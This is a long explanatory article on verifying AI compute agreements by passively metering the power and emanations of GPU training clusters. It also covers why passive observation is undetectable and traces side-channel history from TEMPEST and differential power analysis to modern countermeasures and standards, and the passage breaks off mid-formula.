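# Monitoring the power and emanations of AI training clusters to verify compute agreements, and why passive observation leaves no trace

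## What an AI agreement would need to check, and what a training cluster gives off

In compute verification, an outside party (the verifier) checks how an organisation (the operator) uses its AI chips, or "compute" (computing power). The verifier might be a foreign government or an international inspectorate, and the operator may have reasons to mislead it. Most proposals concern data centres where thousands of graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that do most AI work, run together as a cluster. Training on such a cluster changes a model's parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour. Inference uses a finished model to produce outputs such as text. A rule may restrict training and permit inference, so a verifier needs a way to tell them apart even if the operator doesn't want to show its code.

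Some researchers propose to verify compute agreements by measuring clusters from outside. A working chip draws current, gives off heat and radiates electromagnetic fields, all of which vary with the computation. A by-product that carries information about the computation is called a side channel, and one that leaves the equipment through space or along its cables is called an emanation. Cryptographers also claim that a machine cannot detect someone who only listens to it, which makes the idea more attractive.

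### Why the proposals aim at computing

Baker, Kulp and colleagues argue in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) that states may refuse to limit their AI development unless they can trust others to do the same, because one-sided restraint could leave them at a disadvantage. Harack and colleagues likewise write in *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) that an agreement's political feasibility can depend on whether states can check compliance.

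Computing power is the easiest ingredient of AI to count, because chips are physical objects that sit in buildings and need electricity, whereas code and data can be copied at almost no cost. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) lists necessity first among the arguments for monitoring computing power, since AI systems need it and will probably rely on it more as their abilities widen. The hardware also comes from only a few companies. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) notes that the Taiwanese firm TSMC fabricates almost all advanced logic chips, three firms make the high-bandwidth memory used with them, and the Dutch firm ASML alone makes the most advanced lithography machines.

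A compute threshold turns this into a rule. Koopmanschap and Barten define it as a quantity of compute above which a violation becomes possible. An agreement can state it as a total number of arithmetic operations or as a processing speed. Suppose the limit were 10^26 operations, and a chip sustained 4 × 10^14 operations a second while training (both figures are only illustrative). A violation would then take

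10^26 / (4 × 10^14) = 2.5 × 10^11 chip-seconds,

or about 2.9 million chip-days. That is 30,000 chips running for a little over three months, which is hard to do in a basement. Baker and colleagues limit their own analysis to work on roughly this scale: thousands of chips over multiple months.

Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, adopt the threshold as a proxy for danger because regulators already use it and because it makes verification tractable. They expect the proxy to get worse with time. Better algorithms will allow dangerous training with fewer operations, and some of the danger will come from later adjustments to a trained model or from inference. Koopmanschap and Barten note that a lower threshold does not by itself defeat a sensor that monitors each chip, but it does make hidden facilities much harder to find. Meters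 cannot help with a data centre that nobody has found, so everything below concerns chips whose location the verifier knows.

Most of these schemes would require operators to declare their work, and chips already provide a good deal of data about themselves. Nvidia's GPUs, for example, supply readings of power, temperature, clock speed and data traffic through software. But the operator controls that software. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, observe that an operator could invent such on-chip telemetry, or replay readings from authorised work while hidden work runs. A chip could instead sign its readings cryptographically, which is known as attestation. The verifier would then have to trust the chip's security, and Baker and colleagues doubt that current AI chips deserve that trust. An off-chip sensor, a separate instrument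 that the verifier owns, avoids both problems but provides far less information.

### Three different questions

"Detecting training" could mean any of three tasks, and a monitor that succeeds at one will not necessarily succeed at the others.

A verifier might want to know what kind of work a cluster ran. The usual method is to record signals from training and inference on the verifier's own chips, label them, and fit a classifier that sorts new signals into one class or the other. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, identifies two weaknesses in this method. The classifier has to work on chips other than those that supplied the examples, and its examples of disguised training include only the disguises the verifier thought of.

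Verifiers can establish how much work ran through bookkeeping, which Baker and colleagues call compute accounting. The operator keeps a register of what its chips did. The verifier confirms the entries, for instance by re-running samples of the work on trusted machines, and then checks that they add up to everything the site could have done. If the unexplained chip-hours are too few to reach the threshold, no violation took place. Power meters give the verifier an independent estimate of the total. This estimate is difficult to make because two programs can draw similar power but do different amounts of useful arithmetic. Baker and colleagues list modelling the relation between power and useful arithmetic among the open research problems.

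The last question is whether the work matched the declaration. Scher and Thiergart suggest that an inspector with temporary access to the code could record a chip's power draw during approved work, then later use power draw alone to check that the chip stays close to this baseline. Kimpson calls this comparison a signature check and the baseline recordings the reference. The check needs no examples of forbidden work. To evade it, an operator has to imitate one particular program, which is harder than just making the work look different from training.

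If a site declares a chatbot service, a classifier may correctly detect inference even though the site is running a different, prohibited model. The site's operations may add up to a permitted total even though a tenth of them went into training. A signature check may raise an alarm over a harmless program that the operator forgot to declare. That alarm would be correct, since the work differed from the declaration, but it would not be evidence of forbidden training.

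### What happens in a training step

Training repeats one cycle many times. In the forward pass, the chips run a batch of examples through the model and measure how far its predictions are from the right answers. In the backward pass, they work back through the model's layers and calculate gradients, which measure how a small change in each parameter would alter the error. When many chips share the job, each typically handles its own part of the batch, so they have to exchange and combine their gradients before going on, which is called synchronisation. The parameter update then changes the model slightly, and the next cycle begins.

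A chip's power draw depends on what its circuits are doing. Training involves a forward pass, a backward pass and a weight update, while inference has no backward pass or update. The two passes consist largely of matrix multiplication, which keeps the arithmetic units busy. The update does little arithmetic for each number it fetches from memory. Gargiulo and Kulp expect memory bandwidth to limit the update, so the chip should draw less power during it, and they identify this phase as the most distinctive sign of training on a single GPU.

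On a cluster, synchronisation adds a second and much larger pattern. *EasyRider* (2026), a study of power swings in training clusters, describes an ordinary cloud data centre as running tens or hundreds of millions of small, unrelated jobs, with total consumption that drifts over minutes or hours. In a large training run, tens of thousands of GPUs calculate together and then wait together. According to *EasyRider*, clusters of modern chips may shed 80–95% of their load within a fraction of a second, every few seconds. *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (2026) specifies that the swings appear in the whole site's load when most of its GPUs work on a single job.

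*Wide-Area Power System Oscillations from Large-Scale AI Workloads* (Ko and Zhu, 2025) models this mathematically to study the stability of electricity grids. Each iteration has a high-power calculation phase and a low-power communication phase. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) adopts the model for verification. With its parameters, the cycle repeats 0.5 to 1.5 times a second, the high phase fills 55–80% of it, and power in the low phase falls by about 30% of the peak on average. This dip is far shallower than the one in *EasyRider*, so simulations built on the model produce a fainter signal for the detector. In the frequency spectrum of such a power record, the cycle appears as a narrow peak. In practice, the peak's frequency shifts because each step lasts until the slowest GPU finishes, and chips slow down when they overheat or when a network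 link is congested.

Inference also runs in steps, but it produces no such peak because the amount of work keeps changing. A server reads each user's prompt in a short burst of heavy calculation and then generates the answer piece by piece. It handles many users at once, and requests join and leave the group at every step. Kimpson and colleagues therefore model the power draw as noise spread over a broad band of frequencies, with prompt bursts arriving at random. They had to build this model themselves because Ko and Zhu had left inference out as intermittent, small in scale and housed elsewhere. The model's structure follows how serving software schedules its work, but Kimpson and colleagues chose the size of the fluctuations themselves. There are good reasons to expect a steady beat from training and broad noise from inference, but at the scale of a whole site the inference part rests on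 an assumption.

The grid literature is inconsistent about the direction of the swing. *Forced Oscillations in Power Systems Induced by Data Centers Hosting AI Workloads* (2026) describes a dip while all GPUs wait for data. *Detection of Synchronized AI Data Center Load Episodes Using SCADA Telemetry* (2026) describes a brief spike as traffic saturates the network. *EasyRider* supports the dip, as do Ko and Zhu, and a dip also fits better with chips standing idle. A detector that looks for regular repetition could work with either pattern, but one that looks for sudden drops could work only with the dip.

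### Where a sensor can sit

| Place | Signal | What a sensor there can register |
|---|---|---|
| Supply cable of one GPU | Current | Phases within a single training step |
| Near the circuit board | Electromagnetic field, sound | Activity of one chip, mixed with that of its neighbours |
| Power input of a rack or building | Total power | The shared cycle of many chips, plus everything else on the line |
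| Cooling system | Heat | Energy use over minutes and hours |
| Grid connection | Total power of the site | Large swings from site-wide jobs |

Of these signals, Baker and colleagues name power draw, temperature and electromagnetic readings as candidates for off-chip sensors. Sound comes from fans and from power-circuit components that vibrate as the current changes. Nearly all the electricity a chip consumes ends up as heat, so temperature and coolant flow are a fair guide to energy use over several hours. But the metal and coolant warm and cool slowly, which smooths out anything that happens within a second.

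Measurements taken close to the chip capture more detail. Gargiulo and Kulp clamped a Rogowski coil, a loop that senses the magnetic field around a conductor, onto the supply cable of a single GPU and took ten million readings a second. The coil does not respond to constant current, so it can register changes in consumption but not the total energy the chip used. That makes it suitable for a classifier or a signature check but of little use for compute accounting. Readings this fine can also reveal things about the model that the operator is entitled to keep secret.

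Kimpson and colleagues doubt that a real agreement would grant access to every board. They instead assume a meter on the power input of a rack or a whole facility that takes about ten readings a second. One meter replaces thousands of probes, and an inspector can clamp it onto an existing cable and guard it. But it measures only the combined power of every machine behind it, so a small training run can go unnoticed. The SCADA study looks for the training cycle in telemetry from the grid. If one job spans several campuses on separate substations, the same cycle should appear at each one.

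### Passive and active, invasive and non-invasive

Passive observation means recording what a device gives off without sending it anything or changing how it runs. Active monitoring sends the device something or changes how it runs. Scher and Thiergart discuss an example of each. In the first, servers send a signal to a chip and estimate its location from the delay of the reply. The second limits how much data groups of chips may exchange, so that training one model across several groups is inefficient.

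Monitoring is invasive if it requires opening or altering the device, whether the monitoring is active or passive. The location check is active and non-invasive. Soldering a measuring resistor into a chip's supply line would be invasive, even if the inspector then only read the voltage across it. A clamp around the cable is passive and non-invasive with respect to the GPU, although somebody has to open the server to reach the cable. A meter at the building's power input can be used without opening the server.

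Under either term, the verifier still needs the operator's permission. Gargiulo and Kulp write that an observer can read the power channel without the operator's cooperation, but that a probe requires physical access and probably continuous monitoring on site. Both are true, because the operator does not have to supply any data but does have to let the inspector in and leave the instrument alone.

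### How the idea entered the debate

The current discussion of compute monitoring goes back to *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023). Shavit asked how governments could enforce rules on large training runs at home and check one another's compliance abroad. He proposed using logs kept by the chips' own firmware, inspecting chips, and re-running parts of the declared training, with no external power sensor. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil et al., August 2024) groups ten methods by the access each requires.

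In November 2024, Scher and Thiergart suggested classifying a chip's work from external measurements such as power draw. They judged this "likely difficult" against a well-resourced state, since an operator who accepted 20% slower training might make it resemble inference, and they proposed the recorded baseline as a remedy. In 2025, Baker and colleagues included the sensors as one of six largely independent layers of verification, alongside on-chip security, network taps and three kinds of human source. They also warned that many of the technologies did not yet exist or had not been stress-tested. Experiments directed at the verification problem came in 2026, with Gargiulo and Kulp's recordings and then Kimpson's.

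Koopmanschap and Barten compare eight proposals for international agreements. Four include off-chip verification of what chips are doing. Five include monitoring power consumption, but to find hidden facilities.

No treaty or law appears to require any of this yet. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 uses a compute threshold, as did a US executive order of 2023 that President Trump revoked in January 2025, but setting a threshold is very different from letting foreign inspectors measure a data center's power use. In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for handling AI-related incidents, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. In November the US Treasury secretary announced an understanding that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions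 should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Udinmwen (2026) noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side had explained how this would work. Neither commitment sets a limit on computing that a power meter could check. Days after the November announcement, Shih, Song and colleagues (2026) wrote in *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, a paper with both Chinese and Western authors, that further research and testing were still needed to identify verification arrangements acceptable to both sides.

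## Theory: why a machine cannot tell that it is being passively observed

The claim that a machine cannot detect someone who only listens to it comes mostly from research on smart cards, the chip cards that banks and phone companies issue. Each card holds a secret key, a number it uses to encrypt or sign messages, and anyone who learns the key can imitate the card. Kocher (1998) announced in a mailing-list message, *Differential Power Analysis*, that the company Cryptography Research had tried new attacks on many smart cards and found every one vulnerable. The attacks needed little more than measurements of the card's power consumption. Kocher, Jaffe and Jun (1999) gave a fuller account in a conference paper, also titled *Differential Power Analysis*, and Kocher, Jaffe and colleagues (2011) later published a survey, *Introduction to differential power analysis*.

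### How power draw reveals a secret

A chip computes with transistors, which act as switches. Switching a transistor moves a small electric charge, so the current flowing into the chip depends on which transistors are switching at that instant. Which ones switch depends on both the instruction and the numbers it operates on. In the 2011 survey's example, adding the bytes A7 and B9 (in hexadecimal) may switch more transistors than adding 01 and 00.

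Some of the resulting patterns are easy to see. The cipher DES, a standard at the time, scrambles a message in 16 rounds, and all 16 are visible in a recording of a typical smart card's power draw. This reveals no secret, because the number of rounds is public. But some devices running the RSA cipher perform an extra multiplication for each 1 in the key and none for a 0. If multiplications draw more power than the other steps, a person can read the key from a graph of the power draw. Kocher called this simple power analysis.

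Differential power analysis finds effects that are far too small to see in any single recording. For the survey, Kocher and colleagues recorded a smart card 4,000 times as it encrypted random messages with AES, the successor to DES. They knew the key, so they could work out one particular bit that the card calculated each time and sort the recordings by its value. At that moment the power readings averaged 116.9 when the bit was 1 and 121.9 when it was 0, on a scale from 0 to 255. The standard deviation was about 10 in each group, so one reading says very little about the bit. But the noise in an average shrinks with the square root of the number of recordings. With about 2,000 in each group, the standard error of the difference is

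√(10.7²/2000 + 9.7²/2000) ≈ 0.3,

and a gap of 5 is roughly fifteen times that.

An attacker who doesn't know the key can guess a small part of it and sort the recordings into groups based on that guess. If the guess is right, the groups' averages clearly differ, whereas a wrong guess makes the sorting more or less random and the averages nearly equal.

The method worked on a wide range of devices. By 1999 Kocher and colleagues had extracted keys from almost 50 products, and by 2011 researchers had attacked hundreds of devices, including complex chips in which encryption accounted for only a small part of the power draw. The 1999 paper also mentions reverse-engineering unknown algorithms by testing hypotheses about what a device was computing, which is closer to a verifier's task than stealing keys is.

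### What the papers claim about detection

The founding papers treat detectability briefly and rather carefully. In their conclusion, Kocher and colleagues write that the attacks are "non-invasive, making them difficult to detect". They don't claim that detection is impossible, and they give no further argument. The 2011 survey calls the attacks practical, non-invasive and highly effective, but makes no explicit claim about detection. A stronger claim has since become common, that a device generally cannot detect power analysis because the monitoring is normally passive. The words "generally" and "normally" are needed because some monitoring isn't passive, and some devices can detect it.

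"Non-invasive" also covers more in these papers than an arms inspector might expect. Their standard measurement uses a small resistor in series with the chip's supply, and the voltage across the resistor gives the current. Standaert, in *Introduction to Side-Channel Attacks*, reserves "invasive" for attacks that open the chip's package to reach the components inside, so the resistor counts as non-invasive even though fitting it requires cutting into the supply line.

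Passive observation by definition leaves the device undisturbed, so it follows almost immediately that the device cannot detect it. Whether a given instrument meets that definition is still an open question.

### The indistinguishability argument

Let X stand for everything a device can sense: its voltages, temperatures, error counts, the timing of its own operations. X varies from hour to hour, so it has a probability distribution. If observation is perfectly passive, this distribution is the same with an observer as without one:

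P(X | observed) = P(X | unobserved).

An alarm is a rule that takes X and either sounds or stays silent. Since the rule has nothing else to go on, it follows that

P(alarm | observed) = P(alarm | unobserved).

The detection rate equals the false-alarm rate, whatever the rule.

Suppose an operator builds an alarm that sounds by mistake in 1% of the hours when nobody is listening, and that somebody is listening 5% of the time. Passive listening does not affect the alarm, so it also sounds in 1% of the hours when somebody is listening. Of 10,000 hours, 500 have an observer and 9,500 do not. The alarm sounds in 5 of the first group and 95 of the second. An observer is therefore present for 5 of the 100 alarms, or 5%, which is the probability the operator started with. Silence is equally uninformative, since 495 of the 9,900 silent hours have an observer, which is again 5%.

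The operator could make the alarm more sensitive, so that it catches 20% of observers, but it would then also sound in 20% of the hours when nobody is observing. Better sensors or a cleverer algorithm would not help, because the argument holds however the alarm works. Years of data would not help either. Differential power analysis succeeds by averaging measurements until a tiny difference stands out from the noise, but here there is no difference for averaging to reveal.

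No real instrument is perfectly passive, but the argument still holds approximately when the disturbance is small. Let δ be the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any event. The detection rate can then exceed the false-alarm rate by at most δ. If δ is 0.001 for an hour of monitoring, an alarm with a 1% false-alarm rate detects at most 1.1% of observers. In the example, such an alarm would raise the operator's estimate of the probability of being observed from 5% to about 5.5%. These small differences can add up over many hours, so the device has a better chance of detecting an instrument that stays for a year than one that stays for an afternoon, provided it has some way of knowing what its readings would have been without the instrument.

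The premise can also fail because of when inspectors observe, even if their meter disturbs nothing. If they switch it on only when a site is running at full load, full load becomes evidence of observation, and software that can sense the load can use that evidence. The two distributions are equal only if the timing of the observation is unrelated to anything the device can sense. Inspectors can meet this condition by recording continuously or at times chosen at random.

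### Instruments that do disturb the device

A resistor inserted to measure a chip's current leaves a trace because it slightly lowers the voltage that reaches the chip. Nassar, Pankner and colleagues explain in *Late Breaking Results* how a chip can detect this drop with ring oscillators, small loops of logic gates that switch back and forth at a rate that depends on the supply voltage. Inserting the resistor changes that rate. Masle and Luk had earlier proposed an on-chip monitor of this kind in *Detecting power attacks on reconfigurable hardware* to detect measurement circuits on a device's power rail.

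Detection is difficult because other things, above all temperature, also change the voltage and the rate. In *Machine-Learning-based Side-Channel Attack Detection for FPGA SoCs*, Bauer, Nassar and colleagues addressed this problem on commercial chips that combine processors with reprogrammable logic. They tampered with one board by adding a 15-milliohm resistor to its main supply. They removed the fan, heat sink and heat spreader from another, as an attacker would to bring a magnetic probe close to the chip. Each chip then generated a known load for 30 seconds and recorded how its own voltage and temperature sensors responded, and a classifier used these readings to judge whether the board was intact.

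The classifier judged correctly in about 91% of 22 tests for the resistor and about 99% of 168 tests for the missing cooling. A simple temperature threshold would have failed, because an intact board in a 46 °C room with a heavy workload reached much the same temperatures as a stripped board at 30 °C with no workload. The results were weaker on a third board, of a type not used in training. Nobody had tampered with this board, so every error was a false alarm, and the reported accuracies of 83% and 95% imply false-alarm rates of 17% for the resistor and 5% for the cooling. If one board in a hundred contained a resistor, and the classifier still caught 91% of them on this new type, only about one resistor alarm in twenty would be genuine. Unlike the alarm in the earlier example, such an alarm is evidence, because it raises the probability of a resistor from 1% to 5%, but it is too weak to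 justify an accusation.

Bauer and colleagues also state that their method cannot tell whether an attack is under way. It detects the alteration that makes a measurement possible. If the resistor is in place, the chip's readings are the same, or nearly the same, whether or not anyone has connected an oscilloscope.

Magnetic probes disturb what they measure in another way. A probe is a loop of conductor, and close to a circuit the two couple electrically. Homma, Hayashi and colleagues, in *EM Attack Is Non-Invasive?*, go so far as to state that a probe cannot measure the original field without disturbing it, and they built a sensor on this principle. They placed a coil above the encryption circuit on a chip and made it part of an oscillator. With inductance L and capacitance C, it oscillates at about

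f = 1 / (2π√(LC)).

A nearby probe reduces the effective inductance by an amount M, and the frequency rises to about

f′ = 1 / (2π√((L − M)C)).

By this formula, a rise of 5% corresponds to a loss of about 9% of the inductance.

A single coil would have to be checked against a clock, which an attacker might manipulate. Homma and colleagues therefore compared two coils with different numbers of turns. With a probe about 0.1 mm away, one coil's frequency shifted by 5% and the other's by 3%. The sensor also detected a probe that was already in place when the power came on. The sensor added 2% to the chip's area and 9% to its power consumption.

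But it did not work beyond 0.1 mm, roughly the thickness of a sheet of paper, and Homma and colleagues concede that an attacker could still measure from outside the chip's package. The coil that Gargiulo and Kulp clamped around a GPU's supply cable was far outside this range. Such a coil must in principle affect the cable slightly, but to detect it, the machine would have to distinguish that effect from the much larger swings in current caused by the GPU's own work. A meter at the entrance to the building is even further away. A distant antenna collects energy that has already left the equipment and would not have returned. Bauer and colleagues note that electromagnetic attacks can work from a distance in some special cases, without physical access.

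The claim that a machine cannot detect passive observation is well supported for distant instruments, but poorly supported for a resistor or a probe that almost touches the chip. Neither experiment involved a GPU. Bauer and colleagues expect their method to work on other systems that have voltage and temperature sensors, a way to generate load and somewhere to run the classifier. GPU servers have all of these, so an operator could plausibly adapt the method to look for an added resistor. Adapting it to detect a clamp would be much harder, because a clamp neither lowers the voltage noticeably nor requires anyone to remove the cooling.

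### Why quantum key distribution is an exception

Quantum key distribution lets two parties agree on a secret key by sending single particles of light, and its users can detect an eavesdropper on the line. This does not contradict the argument above, because the argument's premise does not hold in this case.

In the scheme that Charles Bennett and Gilles Brassard proposed in 1984, the sender writes each bit into the polarisation of one photon, choosing at random between two ways of encoding it. The receiver also chooses at random how to measure. Afterwards the two compare their choices in public, though not the bits themselves, and keep only the cases where the choices matched. An eavesdropper who intercepts a photon has to guess the encoding and guesses wrong half the time. A wrong measurement destroys the original state, and the photon that the eavesdropper sends on in its place gives the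 receiver the wrong bit half the time. The result is an error in a quarter of the bits that the two parties keep. If they sacrifice 20 of these bits and compare them, the chance that the eavesdropper caused no error is

(3/4)²⁰ ≈ 0.3%.

Real lines have some errors even without an eavesdropper, so the parties look for an error rate above a threshold. The eavesdropper cannot avoid causing errors by copying the photon first, because quantum mechanics does not permit exact copies of an unknown state.

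Detecting an eavesdropper in quantum key distribution depends on sending only one photon for each bit. A current of one ampere, by contrast, consists of about 6 × 10¹⁸ electrons a second, and the heat and fields it causes spread into the surroundings whether or not anyone collects them. An observer can collect a tiny share of them without changing the rest. Quantum mechanics applies to the chip too, but any disturbance it requires a distant meter to cause is negligible next to the thermal noise in the circuit. Even quantum key distribution protects only the photons on the line, so comparing bits will not reveal someone who passively measures the power draw of the sender's electronics.

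### An untraceable reading and a visible instrument

The argument covers only what the monitored machine can sense. A meter is a physical object, usually with a cable, so the operator may notice it by other means. If the operator has a camera in the server room, for example, its pictures are also evidence and could show an inspector.

To add the resistor to the board, Bauer and colleagues had to unsolder a power component and remount it together with the resistor, so that the pair stood a few centimetres above the board. The board's built-in tamper monitors raised no alarm, although anyone who opened the case would have seen the change immediately.

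In smart-card research, the attacker has the card on a bench, and no defender is there to look for measuring equipment. Bauer and colleagues trust no sensor outside the chip because the attacker controls all of them. In a data centre, by contrast, the operator controls the building and can film the aisles, log the doors, inspect the cables and search the racks. A hidden clamp on a server's supply cable would leave no trace in the server's own readings, but a technician might still find it. Covert monitoring is more plausible from outside the premises, for instance at a substation that belongs to the electricity company.

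Under an agreement, the verifier does not need to hide the meter, because the operator has consented to it and probably watched the inspectors install it. Passive measurement is still useful because software on the chips cannot detect when the meter is recording or which recordings the verifier will examine. A program that complied only during inspections would therefore need to get the schedule from another source. The meter must not reveal the schedule either, for example by sending its data over the operator's network as it records.

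An operator who cannot detect observation can assume it is happening. Kocher wrote in 1998 that the most effective defence was to design systems on the assumption that information will leak. He added that in physically large systems, good power-supply filters and physical shielding can make the attacks infeasible. A data centre has room for both, unlike a smart card.

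## Historical record: how cryptographic equipment was protected against passive observation

In 1998, Kocher recommended filters and shielding for large systems. American engineers had devised both more than fifty years earlier, during the Second World War, after they discovered that a cipher machine was leaking the messages it encrypted. The main public account is *TEMPEST*, an article from an internal journal of the National Security Agency (NSA), which makes and breaks codes for the US government. Jeffrey Friedman wrote it in 1972, according to *The Discovery of TEMPEST* (Schneier, 2009), and the NSA declassified it in 2008, according to the trade magazine Interference Technology. TEMPEST was the agency's cover name for the problem of emanations that reveal secrets.

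### A spike on an oscilloscope

During World War II, the US Army and Navy encrypted teletypewriter messages with a Bell Telephone machine called the 131-B2 mixer. It combined each character of the message with a character of secret key, often from a punched tape that operators used only once. In 1943 a researcher at a Bell laboratory noticed that an oscilloscope in a distant part of the lab showed a spike each time the mixer advanced a step. After examining the spikes more closely, the researcher could read the message from them, even though the cipher itself was sound.

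The Army's Signal Corps doubted that anyone could exploit such a faint signal in the field and asked for proof. Bell's engineers moved into a building on Varick Street in New York, across the street from a Signal Corps cipher centre and about 80 feet (24 metres) away, and recorded its signals for about an hour. Three or four hours later they had recovered about 75% of the text.

Within roughly six months, Bell had proposed three remedies. Shielding encloses the machine in metal to hold in its fields. Filtering blocks signals that escape along power and signal lines. Masking produces so many other signals that an interceptor can't pick out the right one. Bell built a modified mixer with shielding and filters, but this meant encasing practically the whole machine. The casing trapped heat, made maintenance very difficult and limited access to the controls. The Army would also have had to send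 every mixer back for rebuilding.

The Signal Corps rejected the new mixer and told commanders to control a zone about 100 feet in diameter around their cipher centres. That zone reached only about 50 feet in each direction, so it would not have kept out the engineers on Varick Street.

After the war, American cryptographers apparently forgot the problem until 1951, when the CIA read plain text about a quarter of a mile down the signal line from the same type of mixer. Filters then suppressed the signals on the lines fairly well, but the equipment continued to radiate through space. A new policy gave signals-intelligence stations three options: control the area within 200 feet in every direction, run at least ten teletypewriters at once to mask the signals, or obtain a waiver. According to the NSA article, the 200-foot figure was arbitrary. It was the largest zone that most stations could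 control, although interception from further away would have been very difficult with the equipment of the time.

### Quieter machines, and users who did not want them

When the NSA examined its other cipher machines, it found that every one of them radiated. In rotor machines, which encrypt with turning wheels, the voltage on the power line also fluctuated with the number of rotors in motion. Engineers called this effect power-line modulation, and a power meter in a data centre would use much the same one.

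Progress on remedies was slow. Engineers made all the relays in a teletypewriter operate at once, so that each character produced one spike instead of five, but the size of the spike depended on the character, so analysts could still identify it. Ten balanced wires should have made every character radiate the same signal, but nobody could keep them balanced. The engineers even tried hydraulics in place of electricity. For the power line, they tried different batteries and motor generators, without much success.

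A volume of lectures for NSA staff (NSA, 1973) describes a better remedy, which the Naval Research Laboratory produced in 1956. It weakened the signals at their source by running critical circuits at one or two volts instead of 60 or 120. Some components had given off signals that were in theory readable half a mile away, but at the lower voltages testers could not detect them beyond 20 feet. Users feared that low voltages would make their equipment unreliable, however. The NSA made the feature optional, and almost every installation went without full suppression.

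The NSA promoted shielded rooms for the most exposed sites. The Atomic Energy Commission acquired more than 50 to house computers and related equipment, so shielding a whole computer room is an old idea. The NSA's room cost $134,000. The Navy had one of similar size but left the door open most of the time, which weakened the shielding.

Evidence of eavesdroppers came from searches of the surroundings, as one would expect if a machine cannot detect passive listening. In 1962 an officer at a small US intelligence post in Japan found a concealed antenna during a routine check of the 200-foot zone. It was under the eaves of a hospital carport about 100 feet away, with wires leading through the wall. By the next day it had disappeared. In 1964 searchers found more than 40 microphones in the US embassy in Moscow. The NSA had learned that ordinary microphones could record cipher machines clearly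 enough for analysts to exploit the sound, and that soundproofing tiles made this easier by removing echoes.

### Protection inside the chip

*Compromising emanations* (Kuhn, 2003) recounts that armed forces had worried about emanations for decades before van Eck's work made the civilian computer-security community aware of them in 1985. Smart cards were then harder to protect. A control zone is useless when the attacker is holding the card, and a card has no room for Bell's metal casing, so designers had to change how the chip computes.

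Kocher and colleagues first address the largest leaks, recommending that the sequence of operations not depend on the key. This leaves small differences that averaging can reveal.

Balancing reduces these differences with circuits that draw nearly the same power whatever data they process. It uses the same idea as the ten-wire teletypewriter and has a similar problem. A modern chip's power draw depends on details that designers can't fully control, such as the routes of its wires and the interference between them.

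Adding noise makes the differences harder to find. Let d be the gap between the average power readings of two groups of recordings, σ the standard deviation of a single reading, and n the number of recordings in each group. The gap divided by its standard error is then

(d/σ) × √(n/2).

If noise reduces the signal-to-noise ratio, d/σ, by a factor of k, the attacker needs k² times as many recordings to get the same result. In the smart-card experiment described earlier, 4,000 recordings produced a gap of about fifteen standard errors. With a tenth of the signal-to-noise ratio, the same result would take 400,000 recordings. Random delays help less, because making the right moment k times harder to predict increases the number of recordings needed only in proportion to k. Attackers can also filter out some kinds of noise.

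In cryptography, masking means splitting each secret into random parts, though the word had a different meaning in the TEMPEST work. For a secret bit X, the chip picks a random bit R and stores it together with a second bit A, which equals R if X is 0 and the opposite of R if X is 1. Each stored bit is then 1 half the time, whatever X is. An attacker who sorts the recordings by X and compares them at the moment the chip handles A alone, or R alone, finds no difference between the two groups. To learn X, the attacker has to combine readings related to both parts. In noisy conditions, the number of recordings needed can grow exponentially with the number of parts.

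### Changing the key before enough has leaked

These measures slow the leak but do not stop it. Kocher and colleagues consider it easier and more effective to design protocols that remain secure even when the hardware leaks. The simplest such protocol limits how many times a device may use a key. If a 256-bit key must keep 192 bits of strength, the device can leak up to 64 bits in total, or 6.4 bits per use if it destroys the key after ten uses.

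A device that has to work for years needs a supply of new keys. Kocher (2005), in *Design and Validation Strategies for Obtaining Assurance in Countermeasures to Power Analysis*, describes a card that puts its 256-bit key through SHA-256, a standard scrambling function, before every transaction and uses the result as the next key. Partial knowledge of the old key is then of no use against the new one. If at most L₀ bits leak during a key change and at most L₁ during a transaction, the remaining strength is

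256 − 2L₀ − L₁ bits.

L₀ counts twice because the chip handles each key in two changes, the one that creates it and the one that replaces it. If 20 bits leak each time, 196 bits remain, no matter how many transactions the card carries out. If the key is fixed, a leak of a thousandth of a bit per transaction can eventually give the attacker the whole key.

A designer can add balancing, noise or masking to a card without telling anyone, because the card's answers stay the same. A new key schedule must be coordinated with the bank's server, which cannot read the card's messages if the card has moved on to its second key while the server still uses the first. Before the first transaction, both need the same starting key and updating function, and a way to agree on how many times the key has been updated.

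Two secure radios have no server to coordinate them, so in Kocher's scheme each contributes random data to a shared 128-bit number, whose bits determine which of two scrambling functions to apply at each of 128 steps. This works only if the manufacturers of both radios build in the same procedure. Kocher wrote in 2005 that most protocols did not tolerate leakage. By 2011, according to Kocher and colleagues, many systems used a tree of successive keys, including the EMV protocol for payment cards.

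### What the standards test

FIPS 140-3 is the main US and Canadian security standard for cryptographic modules, the devices and software that hold keys and encrypt data. It took effect in September 2019, according to Keyfactor's *FIPS 140-3*, and aligns with the international standard ISO/IEC 19790, which has four security levels. The security company PQShield (2022) calls the inclusion of side channels a major change from the previous version. Vendors have to document their side-channel protection at levels 1 and 2, and laboratories test it at levels 3 and 4, although at first they tested it only if the vendor claimed to have it.

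The standard covers only leaks of critical security parameters, such as secret keys (PQShield, 2023). A module could therefore pass even if its power draw revealed which algorithm it was running, which is the kind of information a compute inspector would want.

The US validation programme decides for itself which tests to accept. *CMVP Approved Non-Invasive Attack Mitigation Test Metrics* (Schaffer, 2020) replaces the relevant annex of the international standard with a document from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Saarinen, a researcher at PQShield, expected levels 3 and 4 to use the tests in ISO/IEC 17825, another international standard.

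Under ISO/IEC 17825, a laboratory can test a device for leakage without extracting its key. It records the device's power draw while the device encrypts one fixed message many times, then while it encrypts random messages with the same key, and compares the average power of the two sets at every instant. A difference too large to be chance indicates that the power draw depends on the data. The laboratory repeats the experiment, and the device fails if both runs show such a difference in the same direction at the same instant.

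Whitnall and Oswald, in *A Critical Analysis of ISO 17825*, found that the 2016 edition could fail a device that leaked nothing. It accepted a probability α = 0.05 of a false gap at each point in a recording. The chance that two runs agree on a false gap somewhere among m independent points is

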